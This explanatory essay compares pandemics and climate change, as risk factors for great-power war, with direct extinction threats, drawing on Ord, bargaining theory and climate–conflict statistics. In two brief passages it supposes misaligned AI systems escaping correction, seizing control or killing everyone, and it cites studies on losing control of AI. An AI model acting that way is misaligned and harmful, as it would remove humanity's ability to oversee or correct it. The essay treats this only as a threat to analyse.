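# Pandemics and climate change as causes of conflict, compared with direct extinction threats

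## What counts as a risk factor and what as a direct extinction threat

Pandemics and climate change can kill many people, and governments treat both as security problems, but few researchers expect either to end the human species by itself. The concern about extinction is mostly indirect. Disease, drought or flooding could weaken governments and sour relations between them, which could make a war between nuclear-armed states more likely, and such a war might make extinction more likely. Engineered pandemics (outbreaks of an organism deliberately altered or built) and misaligned AI (an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) worry researchers because either might kill everyone without first causing a war. Comparing these risks requires defined terms, because writers on climate, war and extinction use words like "catastrophe" and "conflict" for events of very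 different sizes.

### Degrees of catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human being. A collapse of civilisation leaves survivors, who may or may not rebuild. A global catastrophe does very great harm worldwide, but humanity survives it. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with the philosopher, put the toll of the influenza pandemic of the early 20th century at 3–6% of the world's population. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, put the toll of the Second World War at 50 to 80 million people. Both events were global catastrophes, but neither came close to causing extinction.

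Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defines it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). In *The precipice* (2020), Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and may be much higher, although people often quote one as if it were the other.

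The wider term also lacks the sharp boundary that extinction has. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to. She asks, among other things, whether to judge an event ex post, by what actually followed, or ex ante, by the prospects at the time. If a nuclear war leaves the survivors with an even chance of rebuilding, then ex ante humanity has lost half of what it could expect from its future on the day the war ends. Ex post, nobody can classify the war until the survivors have rebuilt or failed to, which might take centuries. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI systems, searched the literature for a numerical threshold for existential catastrophe and found none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment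 and recoverable catastrophe as separate endpoints, because deaths alone do not measure how much of the future is lost.

### Tension, armed conflict and great-power war

Geopolitical tension is hostility between states short of fighting, such as sanctions, suspended treaties and military threats. It has no agreed threshold, but fighting does. Much of the statistical work uses the threshold from a dataset that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo maintain together. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties use armed force, at least one party is the government of a state, and the fighting causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year counts as a war.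 An interstate conflict has governments on both sides, while an intrastate conflict is between a government and one or more rebel groups.

A threshold of 25 deaths a year is very low. The 1998 bombing of Omagh in Northern Ireland passed it in one day. Thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, but the same thirty spread from November to February may not, because neither calendar year reaches 25. The definition excludes food riots, as well as clashes between herders and farmers in which no government takes part. Coders record only what the parties claim to be fighting over, which is always government or territory. They don't record whether a failed harvest or an epidemic contributed to the conflict, so researchers have to establish that separately, usually by matching conflict years against weather or disease records.

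A great-power war is a war between two or more of the most powerful states, most of which have nuclear weapons. There is no official list of great powers, but nearly every unofficial list includes the United States, China and Russia. In the dataset, a war between two of them would count as just another interstate conflict with more than 1,000 deaths. So a finding that hot years bring more "armed conflict" may rest almost entirely on small rebellions, and applying it to great-power war requires a further argument.

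### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord uses "risk factor" for something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. The standard example is great-power war. Tse compares it to smoking, which leads to death in many ways, including through lung cancer. A doctor who counted only the final illnesses would miss their common cause. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, war might raise the risk by pushing states to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the development of worse ones.

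Ord also gives the idea a size. Write X for an existential catastrophe within some period, say a century, and F for the factor. Then:

contribution of F = P(X, with F at its present level) − P(X, with F at its lowest feasible level)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of existential catastrophe this century is 10%, and that it would be 9% if great-power war could not happen. Great-power war then contributes one percentage point. If holding warming to the lowest feasible level would reduce the probability from 10% to 9.5%, then warming contributes half a percentage point.

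These contributions cannot be added together. If warming does its damage only by making great-power war more likely, then removing both factors lowers the risk to 9%, not 8.5%, because the half point from warming is already part of the full point from war. Ord acknowledged to Wiblin and colleagues that risk factors overlap in general, so eliminating one changes what eliminating the next would achieve. The amount that climate change and pandemics add to existential risk through great-power war therefore cannot exceed the total that great-power war contributes.

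In the interview Ord describes the measure as a button. Press it, and great-power war is off the table for a century; how much of the total risk goes with it? The image is useful because it shows that the two probabilities must describe the same world with one thing changed. Comparing tense decades with calm ones would not give the answer, since the tense decades may have differed in other ways as well. The measure also puts factors and direct threats into the same unit, so that one can set great-power war beside asteroids. (Ord's own guess is that war matters more than asteroids, and more than climate change does as a factor.)

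He also thinks the concept is dangerous. Almost everything, including education, affects existential risk a little, so people may use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Showing that something is a risk factor therefore settles very little without an estimate of how much it raises the risk.

The same thing can be both a risk factor and a direct threat, which some critics give as a reason to distrust the distinction. Climate change is an example. Ord looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and found that substantial parts of the Earth would stay habitable. He knows of no mechanism by which warming would cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse, but he leaves a small probability for one that nobody has thought of. As a precedent he cites nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, which scientists described only in 1982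 and 1983, almost four decades after the first atomic bombs. On this account, the direct risk from climate change comes from mechanisms the models may miss, while the indirect risk comes through steps that can at least be named.

### "Threat multiplier"

Security officials use the term "threat multiplier", which sounds like Ord's term but means something else. CNA, an American research organisation whose initials stood for Center for Naval Analyses, assembled a board of retired generals and admirals to study how climate change would affect national security. Their April 2007 report called climate change a "threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. *Climate Change as a “Threat Multiplier”* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) credits the phrase to the board under the leadership of Sherri Goodman, who co-wrote the paper. She told the Wilson Center, a research institute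 in Washington, that it was a play on "force multiplier", the military term for something that makes a force more effective.

A threat multiplier worsens existing causes of conflict and does not create new ones. CNA described how food production falls, disease spreads, clean water runs short and people move, and how governments that were already weak then give way to internal conflict, extremism or authoritarian rule. The United States might then send forces to restore order. Tension would rise even in stable regions, as Europe and the United States came under pressure to admit more migrants. These findings do not include war between great powers. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2014) reported that when the board met again in 2014, it called climate change a "catalyst for instability and conflict", which is a stronger causal claim about the same kind of outcome.

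The military board was writing about instability, while Ord was writing about existential catastrophe. Climate change could easily double the number of small rebellions while barely changing the chance of extinction. How much a risk factor matters also depends on the size of the risk it multiplies. Doubling a risk of one in 10,000 adds one in 10,000, while raising a risk of one in ten by a tenth adds one in 100, which is a hundred times as much. Arden Koehler made a similar point when she and her colleagues interviewed Ord.

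### The chain from a shock to extinction

The indirect case, as people usually make it for pandemics and climate change, has six links.

1. A shock: an epidemic, a drought, a flood, an unusually hot year.
2. Strain inside a state. Harvests and incomes fall, people move, and the government loses revenue or authority.
3. Tension or fighting, either between groups within the state or with a neighbour over water, borders, refugees or blame.
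4. Involvement of great powers, which may arm opposite sides, send troops, or be the quarrelling neighbours themselves.
5. Great-power war.
6. Extinction, through the weapons themselves or through something the war sets off. A collapse that leaves survivors does not complete the chain.

Each link needs its own evidence that it happens more often after the previous link than it would have anyway, since civil wars also start without droughts and great powers also quarrel without epidemics. People often cite evidence for one link as if it proved the whole chain. A study that finds more rebellions after dry growing seasons is evidence about shocks, strain and local fighting, but not about whether the fighting mattered to any great power. Nuclear winter models start with a war and simulate only what happens afterwards. If the first three links were certain and each of the last three held one time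 in ten, only one shock in a thousand would reach the end of the chain.

Ord raises a related difficulty about double catastrophes. Two independent events that each have a probability of one in 100 coincide with a probability of one in 10,000, so an argument that needs both is weak unless one makes the other substantially more likely. The chain depends on this being true at every link, which is the claim to test.

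Climate change could also raise extinction risk indirectly without a great-power war. When Wiblin and colleagues asked how it works as a risk factor, Ord talked less about war than about how warming puts stress on governments and international institutions and uses up cooperation that states could have used to address AI or engineered pathogens. Extinction would then come from one of those direct threats.

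### Threats that need no war

An event is a direct extinction threat if it could kill everyone by its own mechanism, regardless of how likely it is.

An engineered pandemic could begin with a laboratory accident, a state's weapons programme or a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Evolution selects natural pathogens for their ability to spread rather than to kill, but a designer could select for lethality. Ord gives this as his main reason for fearing engineered pandemics far more than natural ones.

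Many fear that people will build misaligned AI systems more capable than themselves and be unable to correct the systems' goals. Such a system might kill everyone because they interfered with its goals, or it might take control and leave them alive. Only the first outcome is extinction, although both can count as existential catastrophes.

### Which evidence bears on which link

Theories of war address why states or rebels fight when both sides would lose less by settling. They cover the step from strain to fighting, and some imply that a shock can make war less likely. Statistical studies cover the path from shock to fighting, mostly within a single state, by comparing places and years with and without a heatwave, drought or epidemic. Case studies, such as those of the Syrian civil war, the Indus river and Covid-19 diplomacy, trace events closely and can reach as far as relations between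 nuclear-armed states, but each rests on a single sequence of events. Records of past wars and models of escalation cover the later steps: how often great powers join a local fight, how large wars grow, and whether a nuclear war could kill everyone.

The evidence on direct threats is different, consisting mainly of biology reviews and trials, tests of AI systems, and reports of AI incidents. Estimates of extinction risk from war, pathogens or AI rest largely on expert judgement because there are no past cases to study.

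## Theories of how a climate shock or an epidemic could cause war, or prevent it

War destroys things that both sides want, so if two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they would do better to agree on that outcome in advance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the standard statement of the bargaining theory of war, which seeks to explain why governments sometimes fail to do so. Under this theory, an account of how a climate shock or an epidemic causes war has to explain what stops the two sides from settling, as well as the hardship or anger that, for example, a drought creates.

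Fearon thinks that leaders who act irrationally and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers suffer the harm both matter in practice. He sets them aside to ask whether war can happen without them.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. If state A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, A's share in the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. The width of the range is the combined cost of fighting, so there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, provided that they can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling.

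A shock that weakens one side shifts this range without closing it, so weakness alone does not explain war. If an epidemic cuts state B's chance of winning from 50% to 25%, war becomes worth $55 to A and $5 to B. A would now rather fight than accept the old even split, but both states would prefer a 70–30 split in A's favor to war, so B should concede it. According to Morgan and Reinhardt (2014) in *Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict*, the central lesson of the theory is that an advantage both sides can observe brings concessions rather than more conflict.

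Private information can rule out any settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Each side knows things about its own army that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20. A hears rumours of an epidemic in B's army and rates its own chance of winning at 95%, but B's army is healthy and B correctly rates its own chance at 50%. A holds out for $75 and B for $30, which adds up to more than $100. B cannot convince A by telling the truth, because a government with a sick army would say the same thing. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than Russia believed, but the Russians had no reason to take their word for it, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. With the costs in the example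 above, smaller disagreements still leave room for a settlement, unless the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

### When a temporary weakness breaks the bargain

War can also break out when nobody is mistaken, if one side cannot be trusted to keep a promise. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this problem, called a commitment problem, arises when power shifts quickly.

Suppose the two states now divide $100 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that, leaving $80 a year for the winner. They are evenly matched until an epidemic cuts A's chance of winning to 20%. Both know that A will recover next year.

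- If B attacks now, it can expect 80% of $80, which is $64 a year.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole $100. Next year A could expect $40 a year from a war, so it will accept no less than that, and B can count on at most $60 a year from then on.

If B attacks, it loses $36 in the first year and gains $4 in every later year. It will attack if it values a dollar next year at more than 90 cents today. A would be willing to promise B $65 a year forever, because a war now would leave A with an expected $16. But both sides know that A would break the promise once its army had recovered.

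Powell's general condition is that war follows between states that care enough about the future if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the coming shift in the chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. The example meets this condition, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. If the epidemic had cut A's chance only to 30%, attacking would have been worth $56 a year to B, and B would have kept the peace. When war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points; if it destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. This route to war is therefore much easier to imagine between lightly armed neighbours than between nuclear powers that expect enormous destruction.

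Even a large shift in power does not have to end in war. The side about to grow stronger can give up some sources of its future strength, such as territory. Fearon notes that European states sometimes made such transfers as compensation.

### Hardship, weak government and food prices

The most common explanation of climate-related civil war is that failed harvests reduce the income people give up by rebelling, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer earns $150 a season, and that joining an armed group offers a 30% chance of a prize worth $400 to him. The gamble is worth $120 on average, less than he earns from farming, so he farms. If drought cuts his income to $90, he joins.

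How long the loss lasts matters as much as its size. If the country becomes permanently poorer, so that the prize shrinks by the same proportion to $240, the gamble is worth only $72 and he stays on the farm. *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, uses this distinction to argue that opportunity cost can explain why civil wars follow bad years, but not why poor countries have more of them. Their earlier paper, *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), argues that each side also fears the other. When times are bad, both sides have less to lose by attacking, and each knows this about its opponent.

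The low cost of recruiting rebels during a drought does not explain why the government fails to buy them off. Powell's argument suggests that a deal fails because the rebels are strong only while the drought lasts, and they expect the government to withdraw its concessions after the next good harvest. An epidemic that closes markets or kills wage earners could have the same effect, although fear of infection also discourages people from gathering in armed camps.

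Vanden Eynde and Vargas (2025), in *Climate change, natural resources, and conflict*, describe a problem with taking literally the idea that drought leads men to fight by lowering their wages. Where many young men have no work, they have no wages to lose. Hardship may instead worsen existing grievances about inequality, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart in most data. Heat may also make people more aggressive without affecting their income. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect in assaults, other crimes and sport, so it applies to individual violence and perhaps riots, but does little to explain why governments go to war.

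Shocks weaken governments as well as households. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, explains that when output falls, tax revenue falls too, and the state can no longer provide services or suppress an armed opposition. Vanden Eynde and Vargas cite research on historical Egypt, where abnormal Nile floods ruined harvests, cut tax collection and left rulers insecure. Epidemics can drain a treasury in the same way. The danger is mainly civil conflict, but it depends on whether the rebels suffer less than the state. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that works on developing economies, makes this point in *Does climate change cause conflict*, noting that a shock may embolden one side or push both to negotiate.

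A bad harvest can raise food prices even in countries where the weather was normal. City dwellers then pay more for bread, while farmers with crops to sell earn more. The opportunity cost of fighting should therefore fall in the city and rise in the countryside. An epidemic could also raise prices, by keeping labourers from the fields or closing ports. The most likely result of higher prices is protest or rioting, most of which falls outside the usual definition of armed conflict. The unrest could become civil war if it splits the army or brings down the government.

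### Migration and blame

According to Koubi, people displaced by drought or flooding might come into conflict with existing residents where they settle, because they compete for jobs, add to the burden on public services and may belong to a different ethnic group. Any resulting violence should appear in the areas that receive them, usually cities, rather than in the areas they left.

Migration is also one of the few ways a climate shock could lead to war between states. Vanden Eynde and Vargas describe a study by Cattaneo and Foreman in which drought-driven migration made the receiving country more likely to start a war in the migrants' country of origin. Cattaneo and Foreman suggest that hostility to migrants damages diplomatic relations, but Vanden Eynde and Vargas do not think the mechanism is obvious. Epidemics probably work differently, because governments respond by closing borders,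 which reduces migration but can itself cause disputes.

Blame is a more plausible cause of conflict in an epidemic than in a climate shock, because an outbreak starts somewhere and people carry it, so there is someone to accuse. When plague reached the United States around 1900, officials quarantined San Francisco's Chinatown, and newspapers in the American West attacked Chinese immigrants as carriers of disease. In a drought there is no comparable group to accuse, although IGC mentions medieval pogroms among the episodes that people have attributed to climate shocks. Within a country, blame is more likely to lead to mob attacks on a minority than to a war with the government.

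Between countries, the main effect of blaming a rival for a pandemic may be to limit what leaders can concede. Fearon discusses the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns as king, but no public would have accepted this. A government that has told its citizens that a foreign rival caused a pandemic may likewise be unable to accept a compromise it would otherwise have welcomed. This could prolong a trade dispute for years without making war more likely, unless the two states were already close to fighting.

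### Rivals, rivers and vaccines

An epidemic or disaster could tempt a rival to attack while its opponent is weak. Powell's condition describes this case, which applies mainly to war between states or other organised societies. The shock has to be large and temporary, and it has to hit one side harder than the other.

The Strategy Bridge's *After the Calamity* describes how smallpox shifted power on the northern Plains of North America in the 1780s. The disease killed up to half of the people in the settled tribes on the upper Missouri, including the Arikara, but barely touched the nomadic western Sioux, who came to dominate them. Few modern epidemics could shift power this much. In *The Song Remains the Same*, Drezner argues that economic and medical progress has strongly muted the geopolitical effects of pandemics in recent centuries. Gradual warming fits the theory even less well. It may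 change the balance of power over decades, but the theory requires a large change within the time it takes to fight.

By contrast, a shock that makes a good scarce gives states something to quarrel about. Rivers are the usual climate example. Koubi notes that Egypt gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile and fears that Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam will reduce the flow during droughts. But states can share water or pay for it, so scarcity by itself should lead to hard bargaining. War becomes more likely if ceding control of the river would also make the other side much stronger in later disputes. Powell calculates that such a concession has to shift the chance of victory by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. He considers jumps of that size less plausible.

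The same reasoning suggests that states will not fight over vaccines. Manufacturers can produce more of them, doses are easy to divide, and a war would interrupt supply. Export bans and resentment are more likely.

Melting Arctic ice could cause conflict by opening up territory and resources that were out of reach. Koubi names Russia and Norway as states with a strong motive to claim them. There is no long-established division of the territory, and some of it could have military value. Because Norway belongs to NATO, this mechanism affects great-power relations more directly than most of the others, without requiring a famine or state collapse first.

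### Too sick, too poor or too pessimistic to fight

The same shocks could also make war less likely. In April 2020 Barry Posen of the MIT Security Studies Program argued this about Covid-19 in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article called *Do Pandemics Promote Peace?*

Posen starts from the historian Geoffrey Blainey's observation that wars usually begin in optimism, because leaders make demands when they expect to win and negotiate when they doubt it. Posen wrote, as quoted by MIT News, that Covid-19 was "weakening all of the great and middle powers more or less equally". Soldiers and sailors live close together and infect one another, as happened on American and French aircraft carriers. Fighting in cities and taking prisoners would expose them further. Posen gave more weight to the economic damage, since governments depend on their economies to pay for armies and would carry pandemic debts for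 years. He concluded that the odds of war between major powers would fall during the pandemic and probably for some years afterwards.

This fits the bargaining model well. If both sides in the $100 example rate their chances at 40%, war is worth only $20 to each, and the range of deals both would accept widens from $30–$70 to $20–$80. If the pandemic also raises the cost of fighting, the range widens further. Posen's other claim, that reduced trade would mean less friction, is weaker. War would destroy trade, so states that trade less have less to lose by fighting.

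Posen accepts that his argument depends on the shock affecting both sides roughly equally. If one side gains a sudden advantage, he writes, its demands may grow faster than the other side can meet them. The effects may also become unequal before the pandemic ends, because a country that obtains a vaccine first will recover first.

*Will a Global Depression Trigger Another World War?*, a reply to Posen, points out that the influenza of 1918–19 did not stop the Russian Civil War or the Russo-Polish War, nor did the Depression stop Japan from invading Manchuria in 1931. Posen attributes the wars of 1919–21 to the collapse of four empires in the First World War. Both could be right, because a pandemic can lower the chance of war without preventing every war. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not refute Posen's forecast, which was about wars between major powers, but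 it showed that the pandemic had not left Russia too pessimistic to attack a neighbour.

World Politics Review's *How COVID-19 Could Increase the Risk of War* argued the opposite, that the pandemic was speeding up trends that already made conflict between states more likely. One was foreign involvement in civil wars, which gives outside powers more chances to clash.

### Less to fight over

A shock can also reduce the value of winning. In bargaining models, a bigger prize means a bigger incentive to fight, according to iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, the outline of an Oxford research project. If drought reduces the prize from $100 to $60 and war still costs each side $20, fighting is worth $10 to each, or a sixth of the prize instead of three tenths.

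A climate shock may reduce violence by leaving less to steal, as cattle raiding illustrates. Koubi cites research from the Sahel in which raids became more common in wetter periods, when herds were healthier and pasture was abundant. Rain also washes away the raiders' tracks. Vanden Eynde and Vargas report that raids in Ethiopia and Kenya increased both when pasture was scarce and when it was plentiful, so both need and greed may motivate raiders. The effect should be weaker for epidemics, because disease kills people but leaves land and minerals intact.

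Extreme hardship may also reduce fighting. IGC notes that people struggling to survive may be unable to spare the time to fight or take the risk. Relief aid can also shift support from the rebels to the government. These arguments concern local and civil conflict. Only a very severe shock would make a great power's leaders preoccupied with survival in this sense.

### Cooperation against a shared danger

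Advocates of health diplomacy and environmental peacebuilding claim that shared dangers can bring enemies together. The first group sees disease control as a way to keep hostile governments talking, and the second applies the idea to rivers, forests and other resources that cross borders. The best-known precedent in health is the campaign against smallpox, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War. Koubi points to arrangements such as the Nile Basin Initiative and to evidence that countries often cooperate over shared rivers. Jackson School of International Studies' *Daniel Bessner on the foreign policy opportunity of the coronavirus crisis* (2020) summarises a broader hope that pandemics and climate change will require unprecedented forms of cooperation.

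Bargaining theory offers some support for the idea that cooperation on shared threats can prevent war. Joint monitoring of a river or an outbreak reduces private information, and a valuable common project gives each side more to lose from war. The theory also implies that cooperation is likely to stop where being cheated once could destroy a state. Fearon compares states that could gain greatly from striking first to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Repeated dealings do not build trust between them, because whoever is cheated once is dead. A state can risk being cheated over vaccine doses or a season's water because it would survive the loss, but it may not survive being cheated over nuclear weapons.

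A shared danger can reduce the risk of war only if the trust states build over health or water extends to the disputes that might lead to war. An agreement signed after a flood would not prove that this had happened, since the states may have signed it because they were never likely to fight.

### What to look for

Most of these mechanisms predict something about where, when or between whom conflict should occur, which makes it possible to tell them apart.

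| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper recruits | More rebellion after temporary income losses, especially from drought in the growing season | The same increase after droughts that harm no crops |
| Weaker government | Unrest after revenue falls, including in districts the shock missed | Fighting only in the damaged districts |
| Food prices | Urban unrest in importing countries after harvests fail abroad | Unrest that follows local weather but not prices |
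| Migration | Conflict where migrants arrive, after a delay | Conflict only where the shock struck |
| Blame | Hostility towards the accused group or country, even where incomes hold up | Hostility that rises equally towards everyone |
| Distracted rivals | Attacks by the less affected side before the other recovers | As many attacks after equal shocks as after unequal ones |
| Competition for scarce goods | The gravest disputes over goods that also confer military strength | Wars over goods that are easy to share or buy |
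| Sickness and pessimism | Fewer new interstate wars during a shared shock, and perhaps a rebound later | No fall even when the shock is severe and equal |
| Less to fight over | Less raiding in bad years and more in good ones | Raiding that rises only in bad years |
| Shared danger | New agreements, followed by calmer relations on other issues | Agreements only between states already on good terms |

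### Why theory cannot give the size of the effect

A single drought can make civil war more likely by lowering farm wages and emptying the treasury. It may also make civil war less likely by shrinking the harvest worth stealing and leaving the army short of food. The models give the direction of each effect under stated conditions but not its size, so they cannot be used to calculate the net effect.

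Under Powell's condition, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war if war destroys a fifth of the prize and the states are patient. This is less precise than it looks, because the condition does not specify how often epidemics cause shifts that large or how much destruction leaders expect. Fearon also grants that private information and the lack of any authority to enforce agreements are constant features of international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why war breaks out in one year and not another. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether a given crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. If so, even a complete account of how a shock affected two rivals would yield only a probability of war, which researchers would have to estimate from many cases.

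## Statistical studies of climate and armed conflict

Researchers estimate the net effect of climate shocks on war from records of weather and fighting. They cannot simply compare hot countries with cool ones. *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) notes that hot countries are on average poorer and less democratic, with less schooling and worse health. Any of these differences could explain why one country fights more than another.

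### Comparing a place with itself

The usual solution is to compare each place with itself at different times. Researchers ask whether Sudan is more often at war in years that are hot by Sudanese standards, rather than whether it has more wars than Portugal. Sudan's terrain and colonial history were the same in the hot years and the cool ones, so they cannot account for the difference. Nobody chooses which years will be hot, so the weather provides a natural experiment, in which chance rather than a researcher determines the conditions.

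Most of these studies use some version of this regression:

C(i,t) = β₀T(i,t) + β₁T(i,t−1) + α(i) + θ(t) + ε(i,t)

C is 1 if place i had an armed conflict in year t and 0 if it did not. T is the temperature there, and the equation includes it for both year t and the year before. α is a separate constant for each place, which accounts for whatever stays the same about it. θ is a separate constant for each year, which accounts for whatever changed everywhere at once, such as the end of the Cold War. Economists call these constants fixed effects. ε is the variation in conflict that the other terms don't explain.

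The coefficient β₀ is the change in the probability of conflict when a place is one degree hotter than it would otherwise have been. If β₀ is 0.02 and the place has a conflict in 10% of years, an extra degree raises the probability by two percentage points to 12%, a relative increase of 20%. A one-degree departure from the average temperature is more unusual near the equator than in Siberia, so researchers who pool studies restate the effect per standard deviation (σ), the usual size of a place's departures from its own average. If σ is half a degree, the effect in this example is a relative increase of 10% per σ.

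Adding more control variables can make the estimate worse. If heat causes war by ruining harvests and lowering incomes, a researcher who controls for income will find little effect, because she is comparing hot and cool years in which people were equally well off. War also lowers income, so income is partly a result of the conflict she is trying to explain.

### The dispute over African civil wars

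Burke, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa*, applied this design to sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 2002. They counted a country as at war only in years when a war killed more than 1,000 people in battle. An extra degree raised the probability of war by 4.5 percentage points in the same year and 0.9 points in the next, according to figures in The Ecologist's *Climate change linked to civil war in Africa*. War was under way in about 11% of the country-years in the sample, so the combined effect was a relative increase of 49%. Combined with climate projections, the estimate implied roughly 54% more civil war by 2030.

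Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disagreed in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (2010). He tried many other models and other measures of drought, heat and war, and concluded that climate was a poor predictor of conflict. He attributed African civil wars to the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, weak economies and the collapse of the Cold War system. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* lists his main objections to the 2009 study: its sample left out violence in the Sahel, its threshold of 1,000 deaths was too strict, and it used country fixed effects. Africa also happened to grow hotter and more violent in the 1980s and 1990s, but after 2000 the fighting declined as warming continued.

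Burke and colleagues replied that dropping the fixed effects brings back the problem the design is meant to solve, and that some of Buhaug's models controlled for income. When they put his preferred climate data into their own model, the estimated effect roughly doubled. Their case was stronger on these points, but their reply also narrowed the original finding considerably. Temperature predicted large wars but was a weaker predictor of all conflicts with at least 25 deaths, which were more common in wetter years. Country data seemed to show little effect on civil wars outside Africa. For 2003–2008, when African incomes grew six times as fast as they had in 1981–2002, the team found no statistically significant relationship. They suspected that growth and democratisation had made the continent less sensitive to heat, though peacekeeping may also have helped.

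Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling Disagreement over Climate-Conflict Results in Africa*, re-examined the two papers and concluded that Buhaug had omitted some statistical tests and got others wrong. This defended the 2009 result against refutation but did not confirm it, because the estimates were too imprecise to either contradict or support it. O’Loughlin, Linke and Witmer (2014) stated the lesson in the title of their comment, *Modeling and Data Choices Sway Conclusions about Climate-Conflict Links*.

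Rainfall has given even less consistent results than temperature. Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug (2011), in *Climate Wars*, divided postcolonial Africa into a grid to match each outbreak of civil war with the local weather. They found little evidence that drought affected the risk of civil war. Political marginalisation, high infant mortality, dense population and a nearby international border explained the local risk much better.

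The disagreement may arise because crops fail both when there is too little rain and when there is too much. If bad harvests cause war, both very dry and very wet years should have more of it, and a straight line fitted to this U-shaped relationship can come out flat. Maertens (2016), in *Adverse rainfall shocks and civil war*, looked only at rain that fell on each country's farmland during the growing season and found a U-shape. The theory that hardship makes rebels easier to recruit predicts this pattern.

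### The 2013 meta-analysis and its critics

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, collected 60 studies on everything from assault to civil war, and re-estimated many of them using the within-place design. In the 21 studies of modern conflict between groups, a change of one standard deviation towards hotter conditions or more extreme rainfall was associated with about 11% more conflict. For temperature alone, the figure was 13.2%. They wrote that the field agreed much more than people had recognised.

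Twenty-six researchers, including Buhaug and Koubi, signed *One effect to rule them all* (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014), a rebuttal to Hsiang and colleagues. They pointed out that other reviews had found no consistent link between climate and conflict, including one by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They thought the results differed because of how Hsiang and colleagues had pooled the studies.

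Buhaug and colleagues objected in part that the studies overlapped. Nearly all of those on modern group conflict included African countries, and more than half covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. Studies of the same wars are not independent evidence, so the average result was less certain than it looked. In *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses* (2014), Hsiang, Burke and Miguel replied that they had already tested for this. Buhaug and colleagues had given an example of two studies whose results had a correlation of 0.6, but the average stayed statistically significant even if every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.7.

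The critics also doubted that an average was meaningful if it combined non-violent land grabs with civil wars, and heatwaves with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Hsiang and colleagues answered that their method allows the true effect to vary between settings, and that it did vary. The standard deviation between settings was two-thirds as large as the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 11%, the effect is between 4% and 18% in about two-thirds of settings, and heat reduces conflict in about one setting in 15.

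Buhaug and colleagues then repeated the analysis with civil conflicts only. They included every main climate variable in each study and used the previous year's climate throughout, so that the weather came before the fighting. The middle estimate was 3.5% per σ, and the range ran from large negative to large positive effects. They therefore concluded that the research was inconclusive.

Hsiang and colleagues found several mistakes in the reanalysis. One line of code searched for a variable named "ti" instead of "TI", which dropped a study with a large temperature effect. The more important mistake was treating the spread of individual results as the uncertainty in their average. If 100 people's ages are spread evenly from 1 to 100, their average age is 50.5, and a statistician can be fairly confident that the average in the population they come from is between 45 and 56. Buhaug and colleagues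 had in effect reported that this average might be 4 or 96, because some of the people were that old. When Hsiang and colleagues corrected this but kept Buhaug and colleagues' choice of studies, the effect was 3.9% per σ and statistically significant. Adding the effects of the current and previous years' climate gave 4.1%, or 11.2% for temperature alone.

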